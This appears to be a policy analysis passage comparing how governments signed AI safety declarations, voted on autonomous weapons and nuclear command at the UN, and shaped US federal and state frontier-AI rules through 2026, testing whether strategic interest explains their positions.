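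The promises about alignment are more specific. Developers promised to build mechanisms for shutting down their models, including during training and internal use, which the EU's AI Act may not cover. Governments promised confidential channels for whistleblowers. All signatories agreed to publish the non-sensitive results of evaluations in a standard format. They also recognised that laws should settle who is responsible for large-scale damage, including across borders.

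The treatment of open-weight models probably reflects who signed. France's Mistral AI and the model-sharing platform Hugging Face were both signatories, and a stricter text would have burdened them more than it would have burdened OpenAI. The signatories acknowledged the danger of people stripping the safeguards from a downloaded model, but they also wanted to preserve the benefits of open release. The shutdown promise covers only operations within a developer's control, so it doesn't apply to copies that other people are running.

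The official versions differ in both their signatories and their wording. The later list, from the Government of the Netherlands, adds three governments to the list from the Prime Minister of Canada but omits the Japanese developer Sakana AI. The signatories wanted urgent results on transparency, incident reporting and risk management. The Dutch text and the host's own, the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), also include "verification", which is missing from the Canadian text. Verification is usually the hardest part of an arms control deal, so it would be useful to know whether somebody objected to the word or Canada posted an older draft.

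US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took part in the meeting, Stanciuc reported, so the United States could have signed, but it doesn't seem to have explained why it didn't. Ten days later, Trump rejected global regulation of AI while Xi called for cooperation on safety, according to Euronews' *Trump rejette une régulation mondiale de l’IA* (2026). China's absence from the Paris list is harder to interpret because it isn't clear that Beijing was asked to sign.

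The EU is also absent from the list, although three of its members signed and the Commission's president had signed the Call seven weeks earlier. This may be because the list is for heads of state and government.

### The signatures side by side

The table uses official lists where governments have published them. For the Call, it shows the position on 21 September 2026.

| | United States | China | European Union | United Kingdom | Middle powers |
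|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Bletchley, 2023** | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Many, including India, Brazil and Japan |
| **Seoul leaders, 2024** | Yes | Not in the session | Yes | Yes | Australia, Canada, Japan, Singapore, South Korea |
| **Seoul ministers, 2024** | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Many, including India and Kenya |
| **Paris, February 2025** | No | Yes | Yes | No | Many, including India and Canada |
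| **New Delhi, February 2026** | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Most of the larger ones |
| **Call for Control, September 2026** | No | No | Yes, through the Commission's president | No | Many, including Australia, Canada and Singapore |
| **Paris, November 2026** | No | No | No, but France, Finland and the Netherlands signed | Yes | Bahrain, Canada, Japan, Norway, Sierra Leone |
| **Pax Silica declarations** | Yes | No | Yes, on supply chains | Yes | Some, including Japan, South Korea and India |
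| **World AI Cooperation Organization** | No | Yes | No | No | Some, including Brazil and Indonesia |

The first seven rows are a fairer test of the interest explanation than the last two, which describe groups that one of the two leading countries built for its own purposes. The other country could be expected to stay out, so counting those two rows in a score would make the explanation look stronger than it is.

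### Scoring the predictions

The earlier predictions were about the content of commitments, so they have to be turned into predictions about signatures. The simplest way is to assume that a government signs unless the text contains something that its position gives it a reason to reject:

- The United States rejects mandatory duties for its developers and oversight by bodies it doesn't control.
- China rejects oversight by a group of governments to which it doesn't belong.
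- The United Kingdom rejects mandatory duties for American developers.
- The EU and the middle powers have no reason to reject any of the seven.

Each cell gives the prediction and then the result.

| | United States | China | European Union | United Kingdom | Middle powers | Matches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Bletchley** | Sign: match | Sign: match | Sign: match | Sign: match | Sign: match | 5 of 5 |
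| **Seoul leaders** | Sign: match | Not scored | Sign: match | Sign: match | Sign: match | 4 of 4 |
| **Seoul ministers** | Sign: match | Not scored | Sign: match | Sign: match | Sign: match | 4 of 4 |
| **Paris 2025** | Sign: miss | Sign: match | Sign: match | Sign: miss | Sign: match | 3 of 5 |
| **New Delhi** | Sign: match | Sign: match | Sign: match | Sign: match | Sign: match | 5 of 5 |
| **Call for Control** | Refuse: match | Sign: miss | Sign: match | Refuse: match | Sign: match | 4 of 5 |
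| **Paris 2026** | Sign: miss | Refuse: match | Sign: miss | Sign: match | Sign: match | 3 of 5 |

Some of these judgements are debatable. China is unscored on the Seoul ministers' statement because its interests gave it reasons both to sign and to refuse. Common thresholds could suit a follower, but American allies were running the process. China counts as a miss on the Call because it says it wants UN members to lead on AI governance, and the Call asked them to. Someone who thinks Beijing mainly feared outside evaluators in its laboratories would score this as a match. China was expected to refuse the Paris 2026 declaration because the text gives a role to the International Network of testing institutes, and China isn't a member.

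The US and British entries for Paris 2026 depend on whether "strict compliance" is a mandatory duty. The table treats the declaration as voluntary, so both countries would be expected to sign. Britain signed and the United States did not, which makes the United States a miss. If the duty is mandatory, both would be expected to refuse, and Britain is the miss instead. There is one match under either reading.

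The rules were right in 28 of 33 cases, or 85 percent. Predicting that everyone would sign everything, which takes no knowledge of strategic position, would have been right in 25. The rules got 7 out of 12 right on the three texts that divided the four individual actors (Paris 2025, the Call and Paris 2026), and tossing a coin would get 6 on average. This smaller count leaves out the middle powers because some of them sign almost anything, so the rules could hardly have been wrong about them.

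This is a poor result for the interest explanation, especially because the rules were written when the record was already public. Better rules might fit more of the record. For example, the United States had a reason to dislike the language about market concentration in the 2025 Paris statement, because most of the dominant companies are American. The New Delhi text has no such language, and the United States endorsed it. A rule that Britain follows Washington would fit Britain's decision in 2025, but would no longer fit its decision in November 2026. Adding exceptions until every cell fits would not be evidence for the explanation.

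A country's strategic position predicts what its government asks for somewhat better than what it signs. The Call's demands and the four answers at the Security Council were close to the predictions, but the signatures often weren't. This is roughly what one would expect if governments can sign without giving up much. Kazakhstan, for example, has endorsed the New Delhi declaration and the Call, joined Pax Silica and signed the agreement for China's World AI Cooperation Organization.

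### Does wider support mean weaker wording?

Eighty-seven countries and the EU endorsed the New Delhi declaration, which places no duties on developers. Nine governments signed the Paris declaration of 2026, which names loss of control and commits them to shutdown mechanisms. Wider support seems to have brought weaker wording, possibly because each additional government removes whatever it dislikes until the text contains only what none of them objects to.

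A 10 February draft in the General Secretariat of the Council's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026) is some evidence against this account. It is dated nine days before the final text and leaves the number of endorsing countries blank, but the wording is otherwise the same apart from small corrections to spelling and grammar. So nobody weakened the text in the last days to win over the United States or China. However, the draft is marked as revised, so the weakening could have happened earlier. India could also have written a mild text from the start because it wanted many countries to endorse it.

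Seven of the nine signatories of the Paris declaration had also endorsed New Delhi, all except Bahrain and Sierra Leone, so they weren't a separate group of stricter countries. Those seven were evidently willing to go further than the New Delhi declaration did. AI models hacked several organisations in the nine months between the two declarations, so some of the difference may be due to fear rather than to the size of the group.

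More texts give a better test. The seven can be graded by what they ask of frontier developers and their governments:

| Grade | What the text contains | Texts and number of signatories, including the EU |
|---|---|---|
| **3** | Demands for mandatory duties | Call for Control (21) |
| **2** | Promises of specific steps | Paris 2026 (9), Seoul ministers (28) |
| **1** | General promises about frontier risks | Seoul leaders (11), Bletchley (29) |
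| **0** | No promise about frontier risks | Paris 2025 (about 60), New Delhi (88) |

The seven texts make 21 pairs, three of which have equal grades. In 15 of the other 18, the text with more signatories is weaker. This pattern depends largely on the Paris statement of 2025 and the New Delhi declaration, which have by far the most signatories. Ten of the 15 pairs involve at least one of them, and without them the pattern holds in only five of eight pairs. Exceptions include the Seoul ministers, who went further than the Seoul leaders despite being a larger group, and the Call, which is both stronger and more widely supported than the Paris declaration of 2026.

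The Call is strong partly because its signatories were mostly demanding things of companies based elsewhere, which is easier than promising something on behalf of companies at home. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft signed the Paris declaration, probably in part because it included phrases such as "where appropriate". A company's weaker promise about its own conduct may still be worth more than a stronger demand from a government that can't enforce it.

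Subject matter also affects the number of signatures. In the same week as the Paris declaration, the United Arab Emirates and dozens of other countries signed a separate French declaration on protecting children from AI, according to The National's *UAE joins French AI safety declaration to protect children* (2026). France hosted both, so the host's diplomatic skill can't explain why the Paris declaration got only nine signatures while the one on children got dozens.

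Whether both leading countries sign may matter more than how many countries sign in total. Only two of the seven texts, Bletchley and New Delhi, have both the United States and China as signatories. Bletchley shows that they can jointly acknowledge a danger as serious as loss of control, but neither text commits them to specific steps to prevent it.

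## Commitments on military AI

A government risks more by limiting military AI than it did by signing the civilian declarations. If a safety test delays a chatbot by a month, a company loses some sales, but an army that gives up a weapon its enemy keeps could lose a battle. Because governments have the most to lose from restraint in this area, the interest explanation should be most accurate here.

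The evidence is also clearer for military AI because the General Assembly votes on most of its disarmament texts, whereas it has adopted its civilian AI resolutions without a vote. According to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*, 49 of the 63 texts the disarmament committee sent to the Assembly in 2025 went to recorded votes.

Much of the dispute is about autonomous weapons, which can choose a target and attack it without a further human decision. Suppose an army sends out 1,000 remote-controlled drones and enemy jamming stops 400 of them. If those 400 could continue on their own, they would still reach their targets. A country that gave up this ability while its rivals kept it would be at a serious disadvantage.

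### Why civilian AI laws leave armies out

The EU's AI Act doesn't apply to AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, and South Korea's AI Basic Act has a similar exemption. The Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI, which countries outside Europe can also join, leaves out national defence. The UN's new Global Dialogue covers only non-military AI.

The EU has a legal reason to exempt military AI, since its member states keep most powers over security. South Korea has no such constraint, but it also exempted its armed forces. Governments with very different positions in AI have made the same exception, which is evidence that restraint has drawbacks for all of them but doesn't show much about how they differ.

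The word "exclusively" limits the EU's military exemption. A company that sells one model to banks and to an army must still meet the civilian requirements for that model, but no civilian regulator checks what the army does with it. The developer's terms may then be the main outside limit on the army's use. *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) describes a public dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic over restrictions the company wanted on military uses of its models. The dispute led the Pentagon to label Anthropic a "supply-chain risk", so setting such limits can seriously harm a developer.

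### Summits on responsible military AI

In 2023, the Netherlands and South Korea started a separate series of summits where governments discuss military AI. The United States launched its own political declaration at the first summit and revised it in November 2023. None of the four texts is legally binding.

| | What it asked for | Endorsed by | Military powers outside it |
|---|---|---|---|
| **The Hague call to action, February 2023** | National strategies and principles for responsible use | About 60 countries | Russia, Israel |
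| **US political declaration, 2023** | Legal reviews, testing, senior oversight, a way to switch off systems that misbehave | More than 50 | China, Russia, India |
| **Seoul blueprint, September 2024** | Human involvement in the use of force; human control over nuclear decisions | About 60 | China, Russia |
| **A Coruña text, February 2026** | Twenty principles, including clear chains of command, risk assessments and testing | 35 of the 85 attending | United States, China, Russia |

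Russia's absence from The Hague is weak evidence of its views, because the organisers hadn't invited it. China's record is more informative. It endorsed the Hague text, which is very general. As Natorski notes, the text's preamble predicts that AI "will drastically impact the future of military operations", but this prediction doesn't commit the endorsing countries to anything. China then declined to endorse the more specific Seoul blueprint. The blueprint's sentence on nuclear weapons can't have been China's only objection, since Xi agreed to much the same point with President Biden two months later.

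The American declaration is the most relevant of the four to alignment. Its signatories should be able to detect unintended behaviour in a military AI system and deactivate the system if necessary. Unlike most commitments in this comparison, this promise concerned the signatories' own armed forces. It changed little for the United States, because Pentagon policy on autonomous weapons already required testing, senior review and ways to stop a system. The February 2023 version included human control over nuclear weapons, but the November revision dropped it.

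In February 2026 the United States declined to sign a text much like those it had signed in 2023 and 2024. It still had leading AI developers and the world's most powerful armed forces, but it had a different president, so the domestic explanation fits this refusal better than the interest explanation. Kenya will host the next summit in April 2027.

### How countries voted at the UN

The General Assembly has voted on autonomous weapons every year since 2023. In 2025 it also voted on a new resolution about AI in nuclear command, meaning the systems that warn of an attack, advise leaders and carry their orders. Each resolution goes to the disarmament committee first and then to the full Assembly. The totals below give votes in favour, against and abstentions, in that order.

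| | Committee | Full Assembly | Selected votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Autonomous weapons, 2023** | 164–5–8 | 152–4–11 | For: US, UK, France. Against: Russia, India. Abstained: China, Israel |
| **Autonomous weapons, 2024** | 161–3–13 | 166–3–15 | For: US, UK, France. Against: Russia |
| **Autonomous weapons, 2025** | 156–5–8 | 164–6–7 | For: UK, France. Against: US, Russia |
| **AI in nuclear command, 2025** | 115–8–44 | 118–9–44 | Against: US, Russia, France, Israel |

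Germany, Japan and Brazil voted for all three resolutions on autonomous weapons. The committee voted again in autumn 2026, with 163 states in favour, according to Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*.

Small changes in the vote totals mean little, since they can occur without any state changing sides. *166 States Vote to Adopt Lethal Autonomous Weapons Resolution at the UNGA* explains that the 2024 total rose from 161 to 166 because Botswana, the Central African Republic, Congo, Eswatini and Grenada recorded votes in the full Assembly.

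A simple version of the interest explanation predicts that countries with advanced weapons industries will vote against limits on autonomous weapons. The United States, Russia, Britain and France together cast 12 votes on these resolutions over the three years, and only four fit the prediction: Russia's three and the American vote in 2025.

The resolutions required little of states, which may explain why so many armed states voted for them. The 2023 resolution mainly had the Secretary-General collect governments' views. The next resolution arranged talks in New York open to every state, according to Stop Killer Robots' *161 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly* (2024). Britain could vote for talks and still keep its long-standing position that existing humanitarian law is enough.

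A more demanding text may explain why the United States changed its vote on autonomous weapons, but it doesn't easily explain why the country also turned against a milder resolution on military AI in general. Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025) summarises the 2025 text on autonomous weapons as a call to complete the elements of an agreement "with a view to future negotiations". The United States voted for the milder resolution in 2024 and opposed it in 2025, when the committee approved it by 166 votes to 5, according to Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*. The main practical result of that resolution was a three-day "informal exchange" in Geneva in June 2026, which Klare (2026), in *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain*, calls the first such gathering under UN auspices. A three-day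 discussion can't have placed much of a burden on the American armed forces. Reaching Critical Will's *First Committee Monitor, Vol. 23, No. 6* connects the voting results to the shift in American politics after President Trump's re-election, and the timing supports that.

### Countries that build the weapons and countries that don't

Treaty negotiations show a country's interests more clearly than votes for more discussion do, because a treaty could take weapons away. Since 2014, governments have discussed autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 parties that restricts arms such as landmines and blinding lasers. The convention works by consensus, so one government can block a decision. Human Rights Watch's *Killer robots UN vote should spur treaty negotiations* (2024) named India, Israel, Russia and the United States as the main countries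 using this rule to prevent progress.

Support for a treaty grew anyway. Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) reports that 42 countries backed the experts' draft as a basis for negotiations in September 2025, and more than 70 did a year later. In September 2026 all 128 parties accepted the expert group's text, according to The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026). But the group was instructed to draft elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature", so a government could accept the text and still refuse a treaty.

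The convention's review conference in November 2026 had to decide the next step. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed opening negotiations, according to Associated Press' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). None of the seven is a leading developer of AI weapons. Reuters' *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026) reported that around 100 countries favoured binding rules, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them. All three have large arms industries and have recently fought wars.

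The parties agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" during 2027 and 2028. They have not settled whether it will be binding. In *UN's Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End* (Deen, 2026), Tariq Rauf, a former official of the International Atomic Energy Agency, says that the text avoids the word "negotiate" and that Russia had insisted on removing "prohibitions and restrictions". The Swiss chair called the deal a significant achievement, while a diplomat from a country that wanted new laws told Reuters it was disappointing but "could have been much worse".

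This split fits the interest explanation much better than the votes did, but it depends on a different kind of strategic position. Russia has no frontier developer to protect, yet it obstructed the talks more than any other country. India is a middle power in civilian AI, but it has fought wars with two nuclear-armed neighbours. A country's arms industry and enemies, rather than its chips and models, predict these stances, so anyone applying the interest explanation to weapons has to measure separately what a country would lose by accepting limits.

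China is harder to classify. In 2018 it proposed a ban on using fully autonomous weapons, but its definition covered only weapons that meet several conditions, including that nobody can stop them once they have been launched. Few armies would want such weapons, so the ban would barely constrain China and would not affect its drones. Downs and his co-authors would expect a major military power to prefer this kind of shallow agreement.

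The governments that want a treaty could negotiate one outside the convention, without the opponents. Rauf mentions the Oslo Process, in which a group of states banned cluster munitions in 2008. The United States, Russia and China never joined. A treaty on autonomous weapons among states that don't build them would have clearer rules than the Geneva talks are likely to produce, but it would restrain few of the armies that prompted it. It could still make the weapons harder to sell or more embarrassing to use.

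### Why rivals agree about nuclear weapons

In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi met in Lima and affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. They signed no joint text, but each government published a summary of the meeting that included this point, which is good evidence that the two leaders agreed on it.

The evidence for a wider understanding is much weaker. After President Trump met Xi in Shenzhen in November 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, Voice of America reported. No written statement released after the talks contained that agreement. China's account included a more general statement that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", which could refer to civilian systems as easily as to weapons.

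Bessent's description may be accurate and still commit the United States to very little. That same month, American diplomats in Geneva opposed binding rules on autonomous weapons. The two positions are compatible if "involved" is read loosely enough to include an officer who approves a mission in which drones then choose every target.

A promise to keep humans in charge of nuclear launch decisions is easier to believe because neither side gains much by breaking it. If handing those decisions to software gave each country a 1 in 1,000 chance of a mistaken launch every year, the chance of at least one mistaken launch over 20 years would be about 4 percent. A country that kept humans in charge of its own weapons would cut this to about 2 percent. Only its rival could remove the remaining risk, so each country has a reason to want the other's promise.

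In return, each would give up a few minutes of speed. The delay matters little to a country whose missile submarines would survive a first strike, since it could wait and still retaliate. The incentives are reversed for drones, because software that reacts faster than a person may win the fight and a single mistake is unlikely to destroy a country.

The agreement with Xi also changed nothing in practice for the United States. The American nuclear strategy of 2022 already required a human "in the loop" for decisions to start or end the use of nuclear weapons, and the United States, Britain and France had made a similar written commitment to other governments that year. The agreement may have added more for China, because Beijing had said less in public about its own nuclear command.

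That makes it strange that the United States and France voted in 2025 against a resolution asking for human control over nuclear command. One likely reason is the resolution's scope. In the text printed in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026), the Assembly "demands" human control and oversight over command, control and communications systems, including those that use AI. The American commitments covered actions critical to a decision about nuclear use, whereas a demand about whole systems could also cover software that sorts radar signals or routes messages. The resolution also treats human control as a stopgap until nuclear weapons are eliminated, and none of the nuclear powers is planning to eliminate them.

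Oversight is another possible reason. Nuclear powers can decide for themselves what their promises to one another mean, but they are heavily outnumbered in the General Assembly. On 4 December 2026, at a meeting the nuclear powers did not attend, the 75 parties to the treaty banning nuclear weapons asked all states to keep these weapons under human control, according to Periódico Zócalo's *Piden 75 países mantener bajo control humano las armas nucleares* (2026). Their request is close in substance to what Biden and Xi affirmed, so the main disagreement seems to be over who writes the rule.

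Human control over launch also leaves part of the alignment problem unsolved. A president who has ten minutes to make the final decision will rely on whatever the warning system reports. If a misaligned or mistaken model produces a false report, the president could order a launch because of it without breaking the promise. The Assembly's broader wording covers this danger better than the bilateral wording does.

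### What nine publics think

Governments might also be following their voters. Jungherr and colleagues analysed an online survey of 9,000 people that Ipsos ran in January 2026, with 1,000 respondents each in the United States, China, Taiwan, the United Kingdom, Germany, France, Italy, Spain and Finland. Respondents rated how appropriate six military uses of AI were on a seven-point scale. Three uses involved lethal force and three didn't, and the AI's autonomy varied within each group. The uses ranged from analysing satellite images and recommending evacuation routes to a defence system that finds and destroys enemy units without human intervention.

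That last use had the least support in every country. Respondents preferred non-lethal uses to lethal ones, and their support fell as the AI became more autonomous. Except on fully autonomous killing, moral objections to such weapons only weakly predicted people's opinions. The best predictor of support for military AI was a belief that AI benefits society, followed by hawkish views on the use of force.

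People who saw greater risks in AI were also more supportive of its military use. The researchers had not expected this, and suggest that some respondents see military AI as a strategic necessity. If so, frightening the public about AI in general might not increase demand for limits on AI weapons.

The survey gives some reason to doubt that public opinion explains why governments differ. American, German and Chinese respondents all ranked the fully autonomous weapon last, while their governments took quite different positions at the UN. But a ranking doesn't show how strongly people feel, and few voters choose a government based on its drone policy. The survey also left out Russia, Israel and India, three of the countries most often accused of blocking a treaty, as well as Ukraine. The Chinese answers are also less certain, because people there may hesitate to criticise their armed forces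 in a questionnaire.

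## When commitments change and strategic position does not

The United States voted for the UN resolution on autonomous weapons in 2024 and against the next one in 2025. Between the two votes it got a new president, but its arms industry, chips and AI developers stayed much the same. This reversal is the most serious problem for the interest explanation, because a strategic position that stayed much the same can't explain why the vote changed. Governments can reverse a commitment within a day, whereas a country's strategic position usually takes years to change.

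### Two presidents with the same lead

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 used the Defense Production Act of 1950 to get information from AI developers. A company training a model with more than 10²⁶ operations had to tell the government about the training, how it protected the model and the results of its safety tests. The order gave officials no power to stop a release. The Commerce Department proposed a rule requiring quarterly reports in September 2024 but never finished it.

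President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day in office. The American lead over China had not changed since the day before. The Republican Party had promised in its July 2024 platform to repeal the order, so the revocation was probably not a response to competition from the Chinese company DeepSeek, which released its R1 model the same day. The reversal was predictable from the domestic explanation but not from the interest explanation.

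The reversal was also fairly small. Trump removed a reporting requirement, and Biden had never limited what companies could train. So the interest explanation could still hold for large burdens, even though it fails for small ones.

| | Biden, 2023–24 | Trump, 2025 | Trump, late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Developers' duties** | Report large training runs and test results | None of these | Voluntary reviews; a deadline for hiring outside auditors |
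| **Chips for China** | Broad controls, tightened in 2023 | Partly loosened | Tightened for rented chips |
| **Federal testing** | Safety institute, by agreement with companies | The same institute, renamed | The same institute, plus classified tests |
| **Summit declarations** | Signed Bletchley and Seoul | Refused Paris | Endorsed New Delhi, refused the second Paris text |

Chip controls are the best evidence of continuity, because Biden and Trump both tried to keep the best chips from China, though they disagreed about how much to sell. Biden imposed broad controls on sales to China in October 2022, and in his last days in office he issued a rule that would have limited sales to most other countries too. Trump cancelled that rule in May 2025, shortly before companies had to comply with it. He allowed sales of the H200 but kept controls on the most advanced chips, so The Week's *AI: The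 White House's policy pivot* (2026) went too far in describing him as having lifted export controls on AI chips. His administration then restricted remote access in November 2026.

Congress supports the controls too. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes hearings in December at which members of both parties attacked Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, over chips that reached China through a company called Megaspeed. Huang said he hadn't known about the diversion.

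Neither president limited how American companies train models, which also fits the interest explanation. But these are only two cases, and a shared distrust of China could have produced the same chip policy without any calculation about who leads in AI.

### Trump's statements from September to November 2026

On 14 September 2026 Trump called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax", according to Associated Press' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'* (2026). Eight days later he told the UN General Assembly that the United States "totally rejects" any globalist scheme to control AI. Borenstein's *Is it 'killer robots' or 'super intelligence'?* (2026) reports that he compared warnings about AI to warnings about climate change, which he also dismissed. Roytburg's *Trump calls AI oversight a 'globalist scheme'* (2026) notes that the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic were about to ask the UN for oversight.

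In early October the White House set up a Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence (Hashim and Irwin, *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation*, 2026). In early November the president said "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they didn't leave the country far behind China (Reuters, *Trump says AI risks can be managed*, 2026). On 19 November he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that the United States opposed "any form of robust regulation" (Bloomberg, *Trump warns against robust regulations*, 2026). By early December the Force had given frontier developers until the end of the month to hire external safety auditors.

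Trump's position looks less erratic if foreign and domestic oversight are considered separately. He opposed international control of American AI throughout, as the interest explanation predicts for a leading country. But he became more open to oversight at home, even though America's strategic position hardly changed in those three months. This shift is harder to explain by interests. The explanation predicted that Washington would restrict its own developers only with their consent, yet Hashim and colleagues think the administration's approach already amounts to requiring approval before a release.

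### State laws and the bills in Congress

Governments within one country can also disagree, even though they share its strategic position. California and New York have the same chips, alliances and Chinese rival as the federal government, but both have binding laws on frontier AI developers.

California is the harder case for the interest explanation, because OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all have their headquarters there. If governments protected their own developers, California would be among the last states to regulate them. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stricter bill in September 2024, after heavy lobbying by technology companies, but a year later he signed a milder one, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act. New York, which has far fewer frontier developers to protect, passed a similar law, the RAISE Act, in December 2025.

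A defender of the interest explanation could reply that state politicians don't have to worry about losing to China, because national security is a federal job. That would explain why Trump issued an order against state AI laws. But if the reply is right, Congress should side with the White House against the states, because it is also responsible for national security. *Beyer, Matsui, Lieu, Jacobs, McClain Delaney Introduce Legislation*, from Rep. Don Beyer's office, describes the order as designed to establish a moratorium on state AI laws, and the five House Democrats named in the title proposed to repeal the order.

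For much of 2026, some members of Congress sought to override state AI laws. A bipartisan draft in June, the Great American AI Act, would have done so for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* explains that the draft covered laws specifically regulating model development. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) counted three state laws on frontier developers that it could have overridden. In September, Senate negotiators were still working on a draft that would override state laws but also impose a duty of care and let the government block unsafe models, according to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026).

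By 4 December, members of Congress had put forward three major proposals on frontier AI, none of which would override stronger state laws. The table compares the proposals with the two state laws.

| | Main duties | Who checks | Can the government block a model? | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **California's Act** | Publish plans for handling catastrophic risks; report serious incidents within 15 days | State emergency office and attorney general | No | In force since January 2026; fines up to $1 million |
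| **New York's RAISE Act** | Similar plans; report incidents within 72 hours | A new state office and the attorney general | No | Applies from January 2027; fines up to $3 million for repeat violations |
| **FRONTIER Act, revised** | Evaluations, but no binding federal safety standards | Independent verification organisations | Yes | Proposed in the House |
| **MONITOR Act** | Get approval before releasing an advanced model | Independent verification organisations | Yes | Introduced in the Senate on 3 December |
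| **SAFE AI Act** | Meet federal safety standards before internal or public use; liability for a model's unintended harm to others | Government evaluators inside companies | Yes | Discussion draft in the House |

The FRONTIER bill changed a good deal between its July version and the revised one. The July version had Republican sponsors and set uniform national standards for audits, incident reports and catastrophic risk assessments, with duties that depended on a developer's size, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Jay Obernolte, the Republican who led that version, hasn't formally joined the revised one. In a release published by Capitol Releases, one supporter of independent verifiers argued that the technology changes too fast for fixed rules.

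The SAFE AI Act is the most important of the three for alignment, because it covers models that a company uses only internally. It would also let CAISI, the federal testing centre, require companies to keep meaningful human oversight and to limit how fast their models' capabilities grow. Hashim and colleagues say this would in effect allow CAISI to ban fully automated AI research. They mention no condition that China accept the same limits. If CAISI held American developers to 1 point a month on Epoch AI's index while Chinese developers kept gaining 2, a 9-point American lead would disappear in nine months.

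A law like that would count heavily against the interest explanation, which predicted that Washington wouldn't restrain its own developers alone. But it is only a draft, and drafting a bill demands little of its sponsors. One of the three sponsors is a Republican, and most of the bill's measures wouldn't start for 18 months. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), the sponsors call it "a floor – not a ceiling" for state laws.

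### Do the publics disagree as much as their governments?

If Chinese, European and American voters wanted different things, that could explain the differences between countries. The seven-country survey that Lundgren and Tallberg published in July 2026 tests this. In December 2025, the survey company Dynata questioned at least 2,000 people in each of Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States.

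Each person saw nine pairs of imaginary regulations, with three pairs each on AI in the workplace, policing and war. The regulations varied at random in whether they promoted safety or innovation, whether governments or companies wrote them, and whether they applied nationally or internationally. Because these features varied independently, the researchers could estimate how much each affected people's choices.

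People had a clear but not overwhelming preference for regulations that promoted safety, choosing them about 56 percent of the time, compared with 44 percent for those that promoted innovation. This gap of 12 percentage points was about four times as large as the gap for either of the other two features.

| | Support for regulating AI (1 to 7) | Safety or innovation | Governments or companies |
|---|---|---|---|
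| **China** | 5.59 | Leans towards safety, but not significantly | Governments |
| **Germany** | 5.30 | Safety | Governments |
| **United Kingdom** | 5.54 | Safety | Governments |
| **United States** | 5.40 | Safety | Governments |

These publics broadly agree that AI needs rules and that governments should write them. The agreement on safety is weaker. If Chinese respondents had no real preference, a gap at least as large as the observed one would still appear about 7 percent of the time. The publics also split over national versus international rules. Germany was the only EU country in the survey.

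If citizens mostly agree and their governments don't, citizens' wishes can't be the main source of the governments' disagreement. This slightly supports the interest explanation, since strategic position could cause policy to differ from what voters want, but so could lobbying and political institutions. Lundgren and Tallberg judge the US approach the least consistent with public preferences, including those of Americans.

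But nobody asked respondents to choose between safety and staying ahead of China. An American who prefers safety to innovation might answer differently if the alternative were a Chinese lead, which a president has to consider. Respondents with high incomes, high levels of education and professional jobs preferred safety less strongly. Most officials come from this group, so their background, rather than strategy, might explain part of the gap between governments and voters.

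The survey can't explain the American reversals because it measured opinion only once, before the incidents of 2026. But people who saw AI as risky or unpredictable preferred safety more strongly, which suggests that incidents could increase support for safety by making AI seem riskier. Left-right ideology made no difference.

### An alarm and a lobbying campaign

In May 2026, a new capability and a lobbying campaign pushed the White House in opposite directions within a few weeks. Anthropic's Mythos could find security flaws in almost all websites, according to Semafor's *White House reportedly weighs vetting AI models* (2026). The administration, which had mostly left AI alone, began to consider vetting models before their release. Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* contrasts this with Vice President Vance's 2025 Paris speech, in which he said "hand-wringing about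 safety" wouldn't win the AI future.

Kahn (2026) reported in *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* that technology billionaires then persuaded Trump to back off. TechCentral.ie attributed the decision to a last-minute intervention by David Sacks, the venture capitalist who had been advising Trump on AI. Although all three men served a country with the same strategic position, a White House official said that Sacks wanted a more hands-off approach, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wanted to go further, and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, was stuck between them.

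Trump still signed an order within two weeks, with a shorter review than the draft's. The lobbying probably explains the delay and may explain the shorter review, but Mythos better explains why an administration that had promised to leave AI companies alone wanted a review at all.

Lobbying is also weak as a general explanation, because AI companies lobby on several sides. Sacks accused Anthropic in 2025 of a "regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", meaning it wanted rules that would hurt its competitors. *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns* (Albergotti, 2025) called this a convenient line for people who want faster development. By September 2026 the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic were asking for oversight, and Trump rejected it. Whatever a government does, some company will have asked for it, so a lobbying explanation is only useful if it predicts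 which companies will get their way.

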